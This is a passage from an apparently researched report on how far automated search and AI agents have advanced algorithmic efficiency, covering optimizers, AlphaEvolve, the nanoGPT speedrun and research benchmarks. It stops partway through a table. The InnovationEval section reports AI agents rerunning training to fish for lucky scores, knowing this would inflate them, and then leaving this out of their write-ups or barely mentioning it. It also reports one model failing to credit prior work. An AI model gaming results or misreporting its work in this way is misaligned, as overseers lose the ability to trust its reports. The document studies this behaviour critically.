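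How much compute the new design, called Primer, saved depends heavily on the comparison. A model of about 500 million parameters reached the final quality of Google's original T5 design with 4.2 times less compute. It reached the final quality of a Transformer with the best known human refinements with half the compute. But that refined Transformer needed only 1.2 times as much compute as Primer to match the original T5 (4,600 TPU-hours against 3,800). Anyone can inflate such figures, as So and colleagues acknowledge, by training the baseline for longer than necessary, since a model of fixed size improves more and more slowly.

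Even the factor of 2 would make the search worthwhile. It saved about 8,200 TPU-hours on one run, so four such runs would save more than the 27,500 TPU-hours the search took, though this comparison is approximate because the chips were of different generations. Squared ReLU is still used, for example in Nvidia's Nemotron language models. Small convolutions are also common in newer alternatives to attention, though these have several origins.

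### Learned optimizers

The simplest optimizer, plain gradient descent, moves a network's parameters $\theta$ against the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss $L$ rises fastest:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. A learned optimizer replaces the last term with the output of another neural network, whose own parameters come from training on many example tasks.

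Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made the largest attempt, training an optimizer called VeLO on thousands of small machine learning tasks for about 4,000 TPU-months. They reported that, without tuning, VeLO was at least four times as fast as the standard optimizer Adam on half of their test tasks. If a fourfold speedup held generally, VeLO would save three-quarters of the compute of each run, and would save as much compute as its own training used once it had replaced about 5,300 TPU-months of training with Adam.

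VeLO's reported advantage did not hold up in later tests. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) compared it with five ordinary optimizers at default settings on four tasks from AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training methods run by the industry consortium MLCommons. After a fixed number of steps, VeLO had the lowest training loss on only one task. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, its training loss was more than twice that of the best competitor, although it did better on images it had not trained on.

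VeLO also needed tuning after all, since users must specify the number of training steps in advance. With one setting, it reached the target training loss on the first task but not the fourth, and with another, it reached the target on the fourth but not the first. Rezk and colleagues suggest that the original test tasks resembled VeLO's training tasks too closely. This is a serious problem for learned optimizers, because they have to work on tasks much larger than those it is practical to train them on.

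### Lion

Symbolic search instead looks for an optimizer that is a short, readable formula. In 2023, Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google and UCLA announced Lion, an optimizer they found by evolving programs from a version of Adam. The search, which took about 3,000 TPU-days, tested candidates on small tasks and then discarded those that did not also work well on larger ones. The researchers simplified the winning program by hand.

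Lion keeps a running average of past gradients, called momentum and written $m$. At each step it mixes the momentum with the current gradient $g_t$ and keeps only the sign of the result:

$$c_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t$$

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,\big(\operatorname{sign}(c_t)+\lambda\theta_{t-1}\big)$$

$$m_t=\beta_2 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size, $\lambda$ shrinks the parameters towards zero, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are usually 0.9 and 0.99. Suppose that for one parameter the momentum is 0.2 and the new gradient is −1. Then $c_t = 0.18 - 0.1 = 0.08$, which is positive, so Lion lowers the parameter by $\eta$ (apart from the shrinkage). It would lower the parameter by the same amount if $c_t$ were 8. Adam instead scales each step using a second running average, of squared gradients, so it needs more memory than Lion.

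If $\beta_1=\beta_2$, Lion is Signum, an earlier human-designed method, with shrinkage added, so the search's new contribution was the use of two different averages.

Chen and colleagues reported that Lion needed up to five times less compute to pretrain image models, but that its results on language were only similar to or somewhat better than Adam's. Independent tests were less favourable. Jean Kaddour and colleagues found in 2023 that Lion's advantage in language-model training disappeared once they shrank the baseline's steps on a proper schedule. Rosie Zhao and colleagues found in 2024 that Lion, Adam and several other optimizers performed about equally well on language models once tuned. Google used Lion in a search advertising system, and MosaicML trained its MPT-7B language model with it, but Lion did not displace Adam.

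### Testing optimizers fairly

Unfair comparisons are an old problem in this field. A new method can easily beat Adam if researchers tune the new method carefully and Adam carelessly. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced the AlgoPerf benchmark, criticizes a "cycle of hype and abandonment". AlgoPerf limits tuning, fixes the hardware, networks and target quality, and measures how long each method takes to reach the target.

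*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) explains that the organisers of the first competition added randomly drawn variants of the tasks, which penalised methods that worked only on the known ones. Distributed Shampoo won the division that allowed limited tuning, and was about 28% faster than a well-tuned relative of Adam. A schedule-free version of Adam won the division with no tuning. People designed both winning methods. The 28% speed-up is also far below the factors of 4 or 5 in the announcements of VeLO and Lion, which suggests that we should heavily discount such claims until someone else has tested them. It is a separate question whether optimizer gains survive at larger scales.

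### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

The strongest recent result is in reinforcement learning. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a computer had discovered a learning rule that outperformed the hand-designed ones on a major benchmark.

The researchers trained many game-playing systems at once. A separate neural network received each system's predictions, actions and resulting rewards, and set targets for how that system's actions and predictions should change. The researchers adjusted this network so that the systems trained with it would earn more reward. They left the meaning of some predictions unspecified, so this process could find useful quantities to predict beyond standard ones such as expected future reward.

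One version, discovered using 57 Atari games, outperformed MuZero and other leading methods on those games and on ProcGen, a set of games not used in the discovery. The search used 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours, or about 2,700 core-days. A version discovered using a wider range of games did better on several other tests, so results may improve as researchers add environments.

VeLO's rule was also a neural network, but it generalised much less well in independent tests. Perhaps human-designed reinforcement learning left more room for improvement than human-designed optimizers did. It is too early to be confident, because the favourable evidence comes from the discoverers, who experimented on games and similar simulated worlds rather than on training language models.

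### What the searches yielded

The costs in this table are only roughly comparable, since they refer to different chips.

| Search | Search cost | Claimed gain | Stronger or independent test | Present use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le (2016) | About 22,400 GPU-days | 3.65% error, against 3.74% | Tuned LSTMs beat its language design; random search matched its successors | Historical; later searches helped design image networks for phones |
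| AutoML-Zero (2020) | About 50,000 core-days per search | 84.1% accuracy, against 82.2% | None at practical scale | None directly |
| Primer (2021) | About 1,150 TPU-days | 4.2x less compute | 1.2x to 2x, in its discoverers' own comparison | Squared ReLU in some language models |
| VeLO (2022) | About 120,000 TPU-days | At least 4x faster on half of tasks | No consistent gain | Little |
| Lion (2023) | About 3,000 TPU-days | Up to 5x less compute, on images | About equal to Adam on language | Some, but less than Adam |
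| Oh and colleagues (2025) | About 2,700 TPU core-days | Beat the leading methods on Atari | Not established | Research |

VeLO used the most computing power of these searches, about a hundred times as many TPU-days as Primer, but gave one of the poorest returns. Primer started from a design that people had already refined, and it produced changes simple enough for them to check and copy. Choosing a good place to search helped much more than adding computing power.

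Apart from the reinforcement-learning rule, these results are now of only historical interest. Humans designed Muon, the new optimizer that developers of large language models have most visibly adopted. In automated search, language models that write and revise code have largely replaced random changes as the source of candidates. People defined the search space in older searches, but *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) has an automated planner propose it, with 10 to 20 parts of the network to vary and 4 to 8 options for each. Even the smallest such space contains about a million designs, and the system tests at most 160 of them, so its results depend almost entirely on whether the planner chose good options.

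## What have AI agents found when given a score to improve?

AI agents are language models that can write code, run it, and use the results to decide what to do next. Since 2025, several teams have given agents a program and a score, and left them to improve the score for hours or days. The agents have found many real improvements, some in code that experts had worked on for a long time. Nearly all came from adjusting existing methods or using techniques that people had already published.

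### How the loop works

The loop needs a working program and an evaluator, which is code that runs any version of the program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, prompts a language model with some of the better programs found so far, and the model writes a changed version. The evaluator scores the new program, the system stores it, and the cycle repeats. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. Because AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, a version that scores slightly worse can still lead to a better one. Simpler systems keep only the best version and undo any change that doesn't raise the score.

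A language model's changes are much more likely to work than the random ones in AutoML-Zero because they draw on a large amount of published research and code. *AI-Driven Research at Berkeley* describes tests of three such systems on ten research problems in areas such as networking and databases. Each run had at most 100 rounds, and most solutions took under eight hours and cost less than $30. The Berkeley team was particularly impressed that the systems borrowed techniques from distant fields, which specialists easily overlook.

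### Improving code that was already good

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that its system found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces. This made one kernel used by Google's Gemini models 23% faster and cut their training time by 1%. A 23% increase in speed saves about 19% of a kernel's running time, so this kernel must have taken up only about 5% of training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved.

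AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. Both savings are worth a lot of money at Google's size, but they are small compared with the usual pace of progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 1% cut in training time equals about three days of progress.

Less thoroughly optimised code leaves more to find. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformers. (Google sells AlphaEvolve to businesses, and these are its own accounts.)

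The starting point matters as much in a test that Anthropic runs on its own models, which have to speed up code that trains a small language model on ordinary processors. Anthropic reports a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025 and about 52x in April 2026, and estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. Agents became much better at this task within a year, but a 52-fold speed-up is possible only if the original code was very slow. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) mentions an agent that made a calculation on a network 142 times as fast, mainly by replacing plain Python with calls to a standard numerical library.

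Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which it reported on in August 2026, work on keeping AI systems acting as their developers intend. Success could matter a great deal for safety but wouldn't by itself reduce the compute needed to train a model.

### Seven hundred changes in two days

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a very simple version of the loop. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for about five minutes on one GPU, and keeps the change if the model's errors fall. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, or one for every 35 attempts.

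Karpathy then applied the changes to a model with twice as many layers. The time needed to match GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to the *Leaderboard* of nanochat, his project to train small models cheaply. At the earlier pace of about 2.5x a year, this gain would have taken between six and seven weeks.

The changes were small, averaging about 0.6% each. Cunningham and Shetty list adjusted constants in the AdamW optimizer, a multiplier added to one step of the attention calculation, and changes to the random seed, which determines a run's random choices. Gains from a different seed are luck and shouldn't be expected to carry over to another model. Karpathy said the work was "not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)", but that the adjustments were real and he had missed them when tuning by hand.

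It's hard to tell real gains from luck in these experiments because the gains are often smaller than the differences between identical runs. Karpathy trained the previous record-holder seven times, and only four runs beat GPT-2. He averaged five runs of the agent's version, and that average beat GPT-2 comfortably. Most experiments in OPAL, an automated research project from October 2026, ran only once, so any small gains could easily be noise.

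The leaderboard also shows a larger gain, made less than a week before the agent's. A version whose main change was a different dataset cut the time by 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02. A contributor had found that this dataset worked, after Karpathy had tried several others without success. Karpathy's agent could edit only the training code, so it could not have discovered this.

### What people found in the nanoGPT speedrun

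The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest in which people and agents compete to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on eight GPUs. Every record comes with its code, so anyone can see which ideas produced the gains.

The research organisation METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, examined all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, techniques that contestants adapted significantly contributed a factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented during the contest contributed a factor of 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, inventions accounted for only about a seventh of the gain, even though humans did almost all the work.

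About half of that seventh came from a single invention, the optimizer Muon. Introduced in October 2024, it cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, or by 21%. Most optimizers treat a network's parameters as a long list of separate numbers. Muon treats the parameters of each layer as a matrix. It keeps a running average of past gradients, which is also a matrix and can be written as

$$M = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

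Here $U$ and $V$ describe a set of independent directions in which the layer could change, and $\Sigma$ contains the strength of the proposed change in each direction. Usually a few directions are much stronger than the rest, so the weak ones hardly affect training. Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal, and changes the parameters by approximately

$$-\eta\, U V^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Calculating $U$ and $V$ exactly would be slow. Muon instead applies a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very quickly. Each round changes a strength $s$ to

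$$3.4445\,s - 4.7750\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5$$

A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two. Developers have also used Muon outside the contest to train very large models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

By METR's classification, about a third of the later records, or roughly 19, also contained inventions. Their combined speed-up was less than 1.3x, a little over 1% each, so all of them together only about equalled Muon. Counting inventions without measuring their speed-ups would therefore give the misleading impression that the contest became much more creative after its first year.

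The contest also shows that a pause in progress is not a reliable sign that little improvement remains. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, after contestants had already applied a long list of improvements. Three months later, it was 2 minutes and 20 seconds.

### What agents added to it

METR counts four records, all from late 2025 or early 2026, that the official history credits to an AI agent together with a person:

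- Hiverge sped up communication between the GPUs and adjusted how signals skip past layers.
- Locus combined two GPU operations, so that the intermediate results no longer had to go through memory.
- Aster improved how a kernel reads memory.
- Station raised the lowest step size in the training schedule and began training on shorter texts. It also discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings for months.

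Cunningham and Shetty put the gains from the first two at about 1.2% and 0.9%. METR classes all four as imported or adapted, and none as deep. This is weak evidence that agents are less inventive than people, because recent human records were mostly imported or adapted too. If a third of agents' records contained inventions, as with the later records overall, four records would have a 20% chance of containing none. We also don't know how much the human partners contributed or how many attempts failed.

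In June 2026 the company Recursive announced a further record. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that runs many lines of research at once and uses each result to choose the next experiment. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports that the time fell from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, or about 3%, and that this closed 18% of the gap to the hardware limit. That puts the limit at about 67 seconds. The limit presumably applies to something close to the current recipe, since an algorithm that needed less arithmetic could go below it.

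The AI company Prime Intellect has run much larger experiments on another track of the contest. On this track, contestants can change only the optimizer, the starting values of the parameters and a few related settings, and the score is the number of training steps. Slow steps don't affect the score, so a record doesn't necessarily save compute. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which two agents, Claude Code and Codex, made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 GPU-hours. When they started, the best public record was 3,225 steps. Claude Code eventually reached 2,930, and the best human result had meanwhile fallen to 2,990.

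The agents depended heavily on the people they were competing against. The winning recipe used Contra-Muon, a variation on Muon that a contestant had recently published. Claude Code found it only because the agent stopped working and Prime Intellect's staff had to restart it, after which it looked up the latest proposals. In one phase, the company required every idea to pass a novelty check. The agents produced many ideas, but none improved the baseline.

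A later experiment removed the internet connection. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs with 18 models, starting from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The best human result by then was 2,600. The most successful agent, based on Claude Fable 5, reached 3,010 steps in a day and 2,726 after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human result. When it could find no more gains from single changes, it tried pairs of changes that made the result worse separately but better together. This is direct but small-scale evidence that combining changes can yield improvements after single changes have stopped doing so.

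This result is more impressive than the one from May, but it is hard to say how much the agents discovered. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run, and the successful ingredients all resembled published ones, which the models may have learned about during training. Recalling a technique and making it work in a new setting is useful research, but it uses up ideas people have already found.

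### Searching for designs and rules

Two other teams made stronger claims to novelty. ASI-Arch, which a mostly Shanghai-based team announced in July 2025, used agents to search for neural network architectures based on linear attention, a family of alternatives to ordinary attention whose computation grows more slowly with text length. The agents proposed designs, wrote the code, trained small models and analysed the results. After 1,773 experiments and about 20,000 GPU-hours, the team claimed 106 state-of-the-art designs. It called its paper *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after the program that beat the world's best Go players.

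Critics objected that the title greatly overstated the results. The gains were modest, the models were small, and nobody had tested the designs at the scale where developers would use them. The score also included another language model's rating of each design, which is a poor substitute for a measured gain. The team traced about half of the design ideas to published research and most of the rest to the system's analysis of its own experiments. It classed fewer than one in ten of the ideas in the best designs as original.

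The team also reported a "scaling law" for discovery, in which the number of successful designs rose steadily with computing power. If this held for useful discoveries in general, it would be important evidence against the fishing-out model. But the successful designs were those that beat a fixed baseline, and their gains may largely overlap.

AutoTTS (2026) has better evidence for a narrower result, about how reasoning models use repeated attempts at a problem. A simple but compute-intensive method is to generate 64 complete attempts and take the most common answer. According to The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms*, Zheng and colleagues had an agent search for a better rule for when to start, continue or abandon an attempt. They generated and stored many attempts in advance, so the agent could test a rule on them without running the model again. The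 search took 160 minutes and cost $39.90.

The resulting rule tracks how the model's confidence in its leading answer changes over several rounds. It starts more attempts if confidence hardly moves, and no new ones if confidence rises quickly. It gives more computing power to attempts that agree with the majority, and abandons an attempt only if it keeps disagreeing. The rule used about 70% fewer tokens (the fragments of text that a model generates) than the 64-attempt method, with about the same accuracy.

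The rule also worked on a different model and on science questions, although the agent had developed it on mathematics. The researchers prevented one kind of overfitting by allowing each rule only one adjustable setting, from which it had to calculate all its other thresholds. Without this restriction, the agent found extreme shortcuts that saved computing power during the search but gave much less accurate answers on new problems.

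The 70% figure somewhat overstates the rule's advantage, because 64 full attempts is a wasteful baseline. AutoTTS was better than or about level with more efficient human-designed methods. The gain is in inference compute, so it doesn't raise algorithmic efficiency as measured by training.

### Tuning, importing and new principles

We can sort these finds into three classes. Tuning adjusts numbers, rules or code within an existing method. Importing brings in known techniques or combines them. A new principle is a method that works for a reason nobody had used before. The table leaves out the results from Recursive and Anthropic because we can't tell from a total speed-up what kind of change produced it.

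| Find | Class |
|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's faster Gemini kernel | Tuning |
| AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs | Tuning |
| Autoresearch's 20 or so changes | Mostly tuning |
| Four speedrun records credited to agents | Importing |
| The best recipes from Prime Intellect's two experiments | Importing |
| ASI-Arch's best designs | Mostly importing |
| AutoTTS's rule | Arguably new |
| AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication method | New, within a familiar approach |

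That makes three cases of tuning, seven of importing and at most two of a new principle. Counting autoresearch's changes separately would make tuning the largest class by far. The last row is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best method AlphaEvolve's developers knew of, from 1969, needed 49. The result is mathematically striking, but saving one multiplication in 49 is a small gain, and Google hasn't reported using the method to train models.

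The loop may partly explain the lack of new principles, because an agent that keeps only changes that immediately improve the score will tend to reject a new method that needs other settings changed first. In Prime Intellect's first experiment, for example, the agents tested SOAP, a more elaborate optimizer, without first retuning basic settings such as the step size, and gave up on it. But both of the best recipes at the end of the experiment included SOAP.

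## Can AI agents invent methods as good as those researchers publish?

Agents that improve their score on a fixed metric mostly tune settings and import known methods, so their results don't show whether an agent could invent something like Muon. Epoch AI has tested this more directly with InnovationEval, in which agents had to invent a training method as useful as one that researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. In early results reported in Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), neither of the two agents came close. Why they failed matters for the stock of undiscovered algorithms, because an agent that never has a good idea needs a different remedy from one that tests good ideas badly.

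### Matching an unseen invention

The method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from a January 2026 paper. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model one number per attempt. If a program written by the model crashes, that number records the failure but not which line caused it. Many tasks also return text, such as an error message. According to the abstract on the website ScienceToStartup, SDPO uses this text to produce a much more detailed learning signal without a separate teacher model. The model processes its own attempt again along with the error message, which changes the probability it assigns to each token. Training then moves the model towards those revised probabilities, so that it tends to avoid the mistake even without the message.

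Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with no internet access. The agents themselves had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop. They could succeed without rediscovering SDPO, by finding any new method that improved on a strong existing baseline by as much as SDPO did.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and a developer willing to wait could instead train for longer with the old method. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Even that part seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

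Both agents claimed more than this. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also explained at length mechanisms that had very little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on.

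Epoch AI then tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out during the project and whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO, which it did not credit. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but stopped after several disappointing experiments. In a separate run, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. All three models still fell short of the original result.

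### What so few runs can establish

The main result comes from one task and two agents. If agents had a 50% chance of success on a project like this, two independent attempts would both fail a quarter of the time. At the usual 5% significance level, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%. The two failures are good evidence that agents can't yet complete such projects reliably, but weak evidence that they can't complete them at all.

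There is also no human comparison. SDPO succeeded, but many other researchers looking for better ways to train language models at the time found nothing as good. Suppose a skilled researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours would match it one time in ten. Two such researchers would both fail 81% of the time, so the agents' failures would be typical of skilled researchers too. The run with the paper supplied has a similar weakness, since published papers often leave out details and human researchers also fail to reproduce them.

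The transcripts are more informative than the scores. The transcript of even a single run can show that an agent abandoned a method that works, or reported the best result from several repeats without saying so.

### Agents given an unpublished research question

Some papers written by AI have passed peer review. Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. The main ACL conference accepted a paper by another system, Zochi, though people helped to prepare the manuscript. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that this is weak evidence of research ability. Developers can generate many papers cheaply and report only the successes. Reviews are also very noisy. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results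 implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, and had an author of each paper grade the agents' answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the tables of data fed to a model have changed in character. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs and full web access.

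The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Twelve of the project's collaborators had predicted the outcome beforehand, giving a median 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about the engineering expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't get past, but the agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem on their own.

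The agents also had plausible ideas, and their first hypotheses were similar to the human authors'. But they tested these on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. The agent working on personas had planned to explore three methods over about 42 hours, but settled on one after five. The other agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and concluded that no such signal was useful. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use.

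The agents could also consult AI reviewers, which identified many of the flaws human graders later raised. In fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but rarely designed a better experiment. It is hard to tell how good the reviewer's judgment was, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

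The human graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred approaches to the questions. This could have lowered the scores, but it doesn't explain the complaints about tiny datasets and conclusions that didn't follow. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software gave similar results.

### Changing how a model learns

Two papers are a very small sample. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on many more attempts at the narrower job of improving an existing algorithm. It used ten research projects, each with a working algorithm for training, combining or shrinking models. An agent had four hours on one GPU to improve the algorithm, and could check its ideas with a test that needed little compute. The researchers then ran its code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model with an evaluation the agent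 could not access.

On their scale, 0.1 is the score of the original algorithm and 1 is a perfect result. For an improvement, the score is

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{\text{improvement over the original}}{\text{distance from the original to perfection}}$$

One task was to remove parameters from a language model while keeping it accurate. A submission cut perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2, which lowered its logarithm by 30%, from 3.98 to 2.79. The submission scored 0.37.

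The average over 290 attempts was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 0.250. In 124 of the attempts, the agent made the algorithm worse.

These averages don't show how agents compare with researchers. A perfect score in the example requires a perplexity of 1, which means predicting every word of a text with certainty, and no model can do that. Chi and colleagues also didn't measure what a human expert would score. The averages may also depend heavily on one task. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *最强AI改进自己仅得0.16分?* (2026) that several configurations got full marks on a reinforcement-learning task. A configuration that did this and only matched the original algorithm on the other nine tasks would average 0.19, above the overall mean.

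Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 kept the learning process the same and adjusted settings such as the length of training or the size of each step. The other 122 changed the objective, the update rule, the training signal or the data, and they scored higher on average (0.226, compared with 0.126). Setting the models to reason for longer raised the share of submissions in this second group from 8% to 64%, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196.

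It is unclear how much agents would gain by changing the algorithm more often. The agents that reasoned for longer also ran more tests, a median of 16 instead of 4 according to 机器之心, and some of the gain may have come from the extra tests. Stronger models may also be both more willing to change an algorithm and better at everything else.

*MLS-Bench* (2026) compares agents with human-designed methods on 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. The agents saw strong existing methods and had several attempts, but were still far from reliably matching the human designs. They could tune and recombine familiar components, but had more trouble forming hypotheses and deciding how to use a limited number of trials.

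### Ideas that look good until someone tries them

In all of these tests the agents both proposed the ideas and carried them out, so a poor result could come from either step. Si and colleagues (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, separated the two steps by recruiting 43 expert researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from other experts and some from a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before and after the researchers carried them out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the changes in score.

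| Measure | Language model's ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before execution, reviewers rated the expected effectiveness of the model's ideas at 6.00 and the experts' ideas at 4.83. Afterwards, the scores were 4.13 and 4.78. The expert reviewers had greatly overrated the model's ideas, but the study doesn't establish that those ideas were worse than the experts', because the final difference was not statistically significant. Many promising-sounding proposals are therefore poor evidence that a model has found many good ones, even if experts have read and approved them.

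### No good idea, poor execution or false success

Poor execution is the best-supported explanation. Models with prior knowledge of SDPO didn't need to come up with an idea, and they still fell short. Poor experimental judgment was a bigger problem than poor programming. Fable 5.1 gave up on a method that people had already gotten to work, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents dropped reasonable hypotheses after tests too small to be conclusive.

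This makes it hard to tell whether the agents also lacked good ideas, because an agent that discards good ideas after weak tests ends up with the same result as one that never had any. If a good idea has to pass three tests, and an agent wrongly rejects it half the time at each, seven out of eight good ideas are lost, along with most of the benefit of generating more. Si and colleagues avoided this problem by having people run the experiments, but their study dates from mid-2025 and used older models. Sol and Fable 5, with 3,000 GPU-hours each, fell back on existing methods and repeated runs, which is probably the best evidence that newer models are short of ideas, though it isn't conclusive.

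The misleading write-ups are weaker evidence than they seem that the agents wrongly believed they had succeeded. In InnovationEval, the agents had recognised that their reruns would inflate the scores, so their reports were less accurate than their own reasoning. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, and their agents submitted papers that their own reviewer had rated a "Weak Reject". The results may differ because InnovationEval asked for a higher score, whereas a paper can honestly report that nothing worked. Either way, people would have to check the results, so the agents would save less labour.

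The opposite mistake, treating a good idea as a failure, may have done more damage. It is also harder to notice, because nobody reviews the ideas an agent rejects.

### Would newer models do better?

This evidence may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

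The trend is impressive, but OpenAI's agents were given tasks that researchers had already chosen, whereas InnovationEval's agents had to work out for themselves what needed doing. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. InnovationEval has no score from a year ago to show whether agents have improved at invention, and Astra's better result doesn't count as progress because the answer was probably in its training data. Testing each new generation of models will require a paper too recent to be in its training data.

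OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea and AI with helping to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. These are a few recollections from a company that sells the product, but we would expect to see this kind of shift first if agents were starting to contribute ideas. Researchers in post-training, which includes SDPO, credited people with every idea they named for both models.

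## Do AI agents run out of improvements they can find?

If agents mostly tune settings and import known methods, a given model should eventually use up the improvements it can find that way. In experiments so far, agents' gains have usually slowed a lot, although the best recent models were still finding improvements after several days. Running out would matter less if a better model arrived soon or if human discoveries gave agents new things to improve.

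### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty compare an agent to a robot picking apples alongside a person. The robot is cheap and fast but can reach only the lower branches. Each apple is an improvement to an algorithm, and the low apples are the improvements the agent can find, including any that would be hard for people.

Let $s$ be the share of improvements within the agent's reach. (Cunningham and Shetty call it $\lambda$, but it has nothing to do with the $\lambda$ for duplicated effort in the Jones equation.) Suppose people have spent $x_H$ on the search and agents $x_A$, and they find improvements at rates $k_H$ and $k_A$. The share of the stock still undiscovered is

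$$s\,e^{-k_Hx_H-k_Ax_A}+(1-s)\,e^{-k_Hx_H}$$

The first term covers improvements that both people and AI agents can find, so spending on either reduces it. The second covers improvements that only people can find.

The next dollar should go wherever it finds more. A little more agent effort finds improvements at $k_A$ times the first term, while a little more human effort finds them at $k_H$ times the whole sum. If agents are the better buy at first, they remain so until the two returns are equal, which happens when agent spending reaches

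$$\bar{x}_A=\frac{1}{k_A}\ln\frac{s\,(k_A-k_H)}{(1-s)\,k_H}$$

After that, all further money should go to people. Past human effort does not appear in the formula because it shrinks both terms by the same proportion.

For example, suppose agents can reach 60% of improvements, with $k_A=1$ and $k_H=0.1$. The switch then comes after $\ln 13.5\approx 2.6$ units of agent effort, when 0.44 of the stock remains, including the 0.40 that agents can't reach. With another 2.6 units of effort, agents would find only 0.04 more, whereas people would find 0.10 for the same spending.

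### What the model predicts

With the same numbers, we can compare spending only on agents with spending only on people.

| Units spent | Stock left, agents only | Stock left, people only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
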